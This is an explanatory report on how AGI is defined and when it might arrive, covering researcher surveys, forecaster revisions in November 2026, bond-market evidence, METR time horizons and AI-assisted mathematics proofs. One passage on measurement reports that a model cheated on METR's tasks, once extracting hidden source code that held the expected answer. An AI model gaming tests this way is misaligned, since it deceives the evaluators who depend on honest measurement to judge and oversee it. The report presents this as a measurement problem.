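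The familiar one-line definitions fail by this standard. "Human-level" intelligence doesn't specify which human or which tasks. A machine that can "solve any problem" is impossible, because some mathematical problems have no procedure that solves every case. If the definition covers only problems that a machine can solve, its meaning depends entirely on which problems those are. Legg and Hutter's formula does better than most because it specifies exactly which environments count and by how much, but it sets no limit on the resources an agent may use.

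Majumdar also proves that a system can satisfy a definition of AGI for one mix of tasks and fail it for another mix that differs by an arbitrarily small amount. This is partly because the definition is pass-or-fail. If a definition allows a system to fail at 5% of tasks and a system fails at 4.9%, making the difficult tasks very slightly more common pushes it over the limit, though it is hardly less useful. The result is a good argument for reporting scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, but a weaker argument against the idea that some systems are more general than others.

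Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The proof builds on a classical theorem that covers nearly any question about how programs behave. The same theorem rules out a universal checker for whether programs sort lists correctly, yet engineers have good grounds to trust the sorting programs they write. Similarly, the proof rules out a test for AGI that is right about every system, but there could still be strong evidence about a particular one.

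Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, object to the word "general". They argue that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made humans excellent at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and left them poor at much else. For example, many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary programs play far better than he does. He is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. They conclude that a definition based on human abilities mistakes one particular set of skills for generality.

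They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to do anything important that people do, but better, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure success by how quickly a system adapts to a new task. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. With limited energy and computing power, a system that uses them for a few tasks should do better at those tasks than one that divides those resources among many.

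Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, as an idealised computer could, and that nobody claims it is good at every conceivable task. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

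That rejoinder is correct, but it does little to weaken the everyday concept. Nearly all of the possible problems that people cannot handle are patternless ones that nobody would want solved, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives them the same weight as useful ones. Real tasks share a great deal of structure. Careful reading, for instance, helps with law, medicine and software, so a system can benefit from learning across many fields. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one way to build that structure into a definition. The proposed replacement is also vague, because somebody must decide which tasks are "important", and an evaluator who tries to list them will meet the same difficulties as one who tries to list the economically valuable ones.

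Defenders of the term mostly give a practical answer. Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a series of stages, so people don't need to agree on a single endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a concrete standard, even an imperfect one, lets people see how far current systems are from human abilities and where they fall short. But better definitions would not end the argument about how close AGI is. Sarma and colleagues find that much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition.

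## Who expects AGI soon, and how soon?

Forecasts for AGI, and for milestones close to it, range from 2027 to well past 2100. They differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are dating different events, such as a machine that can take over AI research or machines that could do every job. The date of a forecast also matters, because several prominent forecasters changed theirs sharply in November 2026, after the large surveys had closed.

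### What published researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

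Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the 50% year was 2060. It had moved by only one year in the six years before that. Individual answers varied enormously in both surveys. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise average, but respondents had not come closer to agreeing.

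AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents now gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. It excluded people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 responses.

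AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier labs, since those companies now publish less at the venues sampled. Lab staff seem likely to expect HLMI sooner than academics do, given what their leaders say. If so, a more balanced sample would have produced an earlier date. The answers are the best large-sample evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, but they were already more than eighteen months old when published, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think now.

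### How wording moves the date by decades

Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group of respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. This group's forecasts gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2116, which is 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Slow adoption can't explain the long delay, although Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues told survey respondents in both questions to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

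Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The gap persisted in the later survey, where Portfolio gives 2098 for full automation, 56 years after its date for HLMI.

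A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, such as how many years until they would give HLMI a 50% chance. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away for the people who supplied years and 34 for those who supplied probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. This evidence suggests that it matters little whether a survey's central date is 2042 or 2047.

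The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimates for HLMI and full automation both became earlier, and even the slower group's estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that the whole 2022 sample gave. However, estimates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the HLMI estimate moved by thirteen. So the respondents do not seem to have based their new HLMI estimate on their revised estimates for specific tasks. In the year ChatGPT became famous, they may have changed their general impression of the field more than their view of any particular obstacle.

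Most respondents also did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. This is one of the largest differences between the surveyed researchers and the forecasters who made news in November 2026.

### Panels, crowds and a small poll

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also questions superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments but are often not AI specialists.

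*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread for two reasons. They use a demanding definition, under which an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had. An expert who gave that 80% chance and a median date of 2050 would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

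Forecasters on Metaculus, the public site whose two AGI checklists were mentioned earlier, expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026 they expected the "weakly general" system, which works entirely on a computer, in August 2028, and the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car, in October 2032. Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had contributed to each forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this type once put AGI about fifty years away, and that by 2025 even those with a robotics requirement put it about five years away.

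The Metaculus checklists are narrower than the institute's definition, so the two groups could disagree less than their dates suggest. A system could pass a list of four or five tests and still do accounting worse than a good accountant. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is far off have less reason to answer one about it.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

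Two thirds of respondents expected AGI by 2031 or thought it was already here, but an online poll of 103 people is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Just over half of the respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon. Only about a fifth were confident that current methods are enough.

### What the labs' leaders say

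Leaders of frontier labs generally give earlier dates than any of these groups. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted some of these leaders among the credible forecasters who expected AGI in one to four years. Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

Recent statements from the labs are often about automating AI research rather than about AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement was about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Managers may deliberately set ambitious targets, so this goal is weaker evidence of belief than Clark's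 probabilities.

Other statements are too vague to score. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will matter a great deal. Wang gave no date or test, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove him wrong.

### The revisions of November 2026

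The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Its forecasts have since become more cautious than that title suggests. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. An SAR is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human team in the world without it.

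Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an SAR in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down by a substantial amount. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on the update was a report by the evaluation group METR (examined in a later section) on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

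Paul Christiano's forecast that month drew attention partly because he helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He speaks only for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the published version of three public lectures.

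In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "something like maybe a 1/3" if AI stays on its current path and developers do not slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. He says his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to move more slowly than it did.

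Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence in his subtitle, but matching the best expert in each field is a lower bar than Christiano's, so the two forecasts are about slightly different things.

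These three revisions are also not independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Patel all cite the METR report. Patel wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and had been debating the question with guests on his podcast. If the METR estimate were badly wrong, all three forecasts would probably move back together.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has long taken the prospect of superintelligence seriously, agrees with the direction of the change. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

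He also thinks many of the updates came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and METR's findings were roughly what anyone listening should have expected. If he is right, the jump in November reflects the forecasters' delay as much as progress in AI. His own estimate is still much closer to theirs than to any of the surveys.

On 27 November, Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Erdil puts it at about 20%, because he doubts that software progress alone could keep accelerating for long on a fixed supply of chips. Although Erdil is the more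 sceptical of the two, his median date for full automation is 2040, which is 58 years earlier than the date researchers gave in the latest AI Impacts survey. He may, however, define full automation differently.

In *AI #197*, which covered news from early December, Mowshowitz described a joint statement by three US government bodies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and warned readers that AI would gain abilities they had not considered in advance. He also mentioned an OpenAI mathematics paper that may build new theory rather than solve an existing problem, although a dispute over what it should have cited casts doubt on that reading. Yet he judged OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

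| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | When stated | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | October 2023 | No major disruption to science |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 | Feasibility only, not adoption |
| Later AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | Few frontier-lab staff in sample |
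| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | Few frontier-lab staff in sample |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Published June 2026 | Assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | Fixed list of tests |
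| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | Tests include robotics |
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | AGI | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years | October 2026 | Only 103 respondents |
| Jack Clark | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 | |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
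| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | November 2026 | Development does not slow |
| Patel | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | 13 November 2026 | Automated research speeds up progress |
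| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 | Longer if labs or governments limit the pace |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 | |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 | |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026 | |

### Do bond markets expect AGI?

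People can make forecasts without risking anything, so some economists have looked instead at what investors do with their money. The measure they find most informative is the long-term real interest rate, which is what a lender earns over many years after inflation.

People lend to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, because an extra thousand dollars will hardly matter to them then. Someone who expects to be dead by then has little reason to save either. Both would rather borrow more and lend less, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. If investors believed that AGI was about to bring either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real rates should already be high.

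Economists write the growth part of this as

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%. A yearly risk of extinction simply adds to impatience, so a 2% risk adds about two percentage points.

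Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They found that, across a range of countries, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Long-term real rates in the United States were then below 2%. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, whether beneficial or catastrophic, within the next thirty years.

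In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas a growing belief in imminent AGI should raise them. In a simple economic model, the fall means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, the study covers a limited number of releases, and even a good model can disappoint investors who expected a better one.

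Both studies predate the events of autumn 2026, and the inference has weaknesses that newer data would not fix. The most important is that a moderate belief in AGI is hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that money will be almost worthless to her in ten years, because she will be either dead or extremely rich. She should pay about 20% less for a bond that matures then, which raises its yield by roughly 2.3 percentage points a year. If the same 20% chance applies to a date thirty years away, the yield on a thirty-year bond rises by only about 0.75 points. Central banks, government deficits and ageing populations can all move rates by that much. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that investors as a group share Kokotajlo's view, but they reveal little about whether many of them give AGI a 10% chance some time before mid-century.

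The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If the profits from AGI went mainly to the owners of AI companies, workers who expected to lose their jobs might save more while they still had wages. That would push interest rates down, even though everyone believed AGI was coming.

Investors who expect AGI soon may be unable to move market prices, even if they are right. Such an investor can borrow heavily or bet against long-term bonds, but she benefits only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still spend the money, and she gets nothing if AI kills everyone first. Believers with modest savings cannot shift a market this large by themselves, so prices may mostly reflect the views of people who have never thought hard about AGI. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by investors' judgement on AI, and writes in *AI #197*, "Wall Street are, in some ways, not serious people."

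Even a sharp rise in real interest rates would be hard to interpret now, because companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. That pushes rates up even if no lender expects AGI.

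## Why do trends in AI performance lead researchers to expect AGI soon?

Most predictions that AGI will arrive soon are extrapolations. AI companies have steadily increased the computing power and money they put into their models, and have found algorithms that get more out of each chip. The models' measured ability has risen along with these inputs. If it keeps rising at the same rate, systems that can do a skilled professional's job appear to be a few years away at most. A sceptic has to argue that the inputs will stop growing, that ability will stop rising with them, or that the tests measure the wrong abilities.

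The inputs to AI development are growing quickly. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay from early 2026, cites an estimate that compute had been growing three- to fourfold each year. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Customers are paying for a growing share of this. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

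AI ability seems to have grown faster than compute alone would explain. Todd reports that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, has risen faster since early 2024. Todd points out that compute did not start growing faster then, so companies must have been getting more ability from each unit of compute. Todd attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, such as code that passes its tests.

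### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the measure used most often in these arguments. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores reveal little about what a model could do in practice. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

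METR begins with a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

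Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

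| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five values come from the table METR (2026) published in January with version 1.1 of its task suite. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The value for Opus 4.6 appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months.

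The growth rate depends on where the calculation starts. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

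### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to a month-long one takes about 3.8 doublings. A model would get there in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days, which is close to the trend since 2019.

This calculation explains much of the appeal of short timelines. Even the slowest of the three rates gives a date in 2028, so a person can doubt the recent acceleration and still expect month-long horizons soon. But a model with a month-long horizon would not necessarily be AGI. It would succeed about half the time on month-long software tasks that are self-contained and that a program can score. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced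 employee would often need much less time, so a task that METR rates at a month may take that employee well under a month.

Forecasters make further assumptions to get from there to AGI. According to the online essay, the fast trend would bring horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would let AI companies do research about twice as fast, and broadly human-level systems would follow in 2028 or 2029. Todd wrote in spring 2026 that the existing trends would probably lead to "something like AGI" in three to four years. He also describes a common argument that growth should speed up, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks has already learned most of what it needs for several months. One of his readers replied that being able to finish a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior developer ready to lead a project that lasts for years.

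It is hard to know whether the trend has continued since Mythos Preview, because the test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. According to Todd, the longest task takes 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is at or beyond the longest lengths tested, so the estimate depends on a few results. METR's estimate of five hours for Opus 4.5 was already very uncertain, with an interval from under three hours to just over twelve.

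Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so it did not settle how capable the model was.

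In November 2026 METR published new results from tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

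### Hard tests and open problems in mathematics

AI models have also improved quickly at mathematics. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of difficult problems, when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But no plausible correction would account for a difference of more than 90 points.

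Solving an open problem is stronger evidence, because the training text can't have contained the answer. But someone has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the list's maintainer had missed, and the employees withdrew the claim.

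The results of 2026 have held up much better. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* treats this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Researchers had already been close to a solution, so the result surprised them less than its fame suggests.

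On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Roberts, in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, counts more than 350 findings, while Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* counts more than 700 papers. The most striking result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI or its mathematicians later corrected or withdrew some of the papers, so the total is a poor measure of what the model achieved.

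The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that, apart from a known series of exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. This would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. Maier (2026) emphasises in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no conventional paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

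People outside Anthropic checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and describes how volunteers tested it. Using two independent tools, they confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches the accepted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the code does not prove some easier claim. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs by different developers accepted the result. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

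Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version on 26 November and found no errors, and that Andrew Sutherland at MIT also got favourable results. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands the proof yet. A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the same day, but TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that readers have found possible problems in it.

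These checks leave very little doubt that the proof is valid, but they don't show how much of it was Claude's work. Alpöge says that he steered the project toward a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his understanding of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His account may well be accurate, but he works for Anthropic, which listed its shares on the stock market the same week, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

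The proof still came far earlier than well-informed people expected. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These misses are good evidence that experts can badly underestimate AI in a field they know well, but weaker evidence about other fields, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well.

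### Checkable tasks and other work

Developers can check proofs automatically with the proof assistant Lean and check code with test suites, so they can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction or managing a difficult client, where the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

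METR's November results support this worry. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Even in programming, passing an automatic test is easier than doing the job. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which software maintainers reviewed changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

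Supporters of short timelines reply that AI may still become capable in the fields where it is now weaker, only later. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth, from very different starting points, on benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. If time horizons in some field are a hundred times shorter than in software but double every four months, the field is less than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years.

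That reply works only where ability is already growing at a measurable rate. METR says that the data for many of these benchmarks are less reliable than its software data, and the benchmarks still cover only tasks that somebody found a way to score. Nobody has a trend to extend for how well models design useful evaluations, for example. A model that produces no useful designs might be one year or ten years from its first.

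### Half the time, or four times in five

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, which predate METR's correction, put its horizon at 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. Starting from one hour, the horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach a working month, instead of 3.8. At the same three doubling times, that takes about 22, 30 or 50 months from February 2026, which moves the range of dates to late 2027 through spring 2030.

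Higher standards may push the date back much further. If we fit the curve above to Todd's two figures and extend it to 99% success, the horizon is about eight seconds. This estimate is very rough, since METR says that measuring reliability at this level would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to jobs where mistakes have serious consequences.

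METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher reliability should follow after a roughly constant delay. Some commenters on the online essay thought that the 80% horizon had begun to lag in early 2026. Others suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, a view that one commenter attributes to METR's staff. Todd had called the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview a key test and predicted about six hours based on the model's other scores. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measured value was about four hours, which is still roughly four times the value for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

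A 50% success rate can also be useful when a person can check the result quickly and try again. Four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time if each had an independent 50% chance. The benefit is smaller for GPT-5, because further attempts don't help with the third of tasks that it always fails.

Naam's larger complaint is that benchmark horizons bear little relation to real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own research, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The second figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Converting the models' general benchmark scores into METR horizons gives estimates 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR bases task lengths on how long people who don't know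 the project take, but METR has put that effect at up to tenfold, too small to explain the whole difference.

He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to its September post of the same name, estimates that agents improved substantially on longer tasks. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months.

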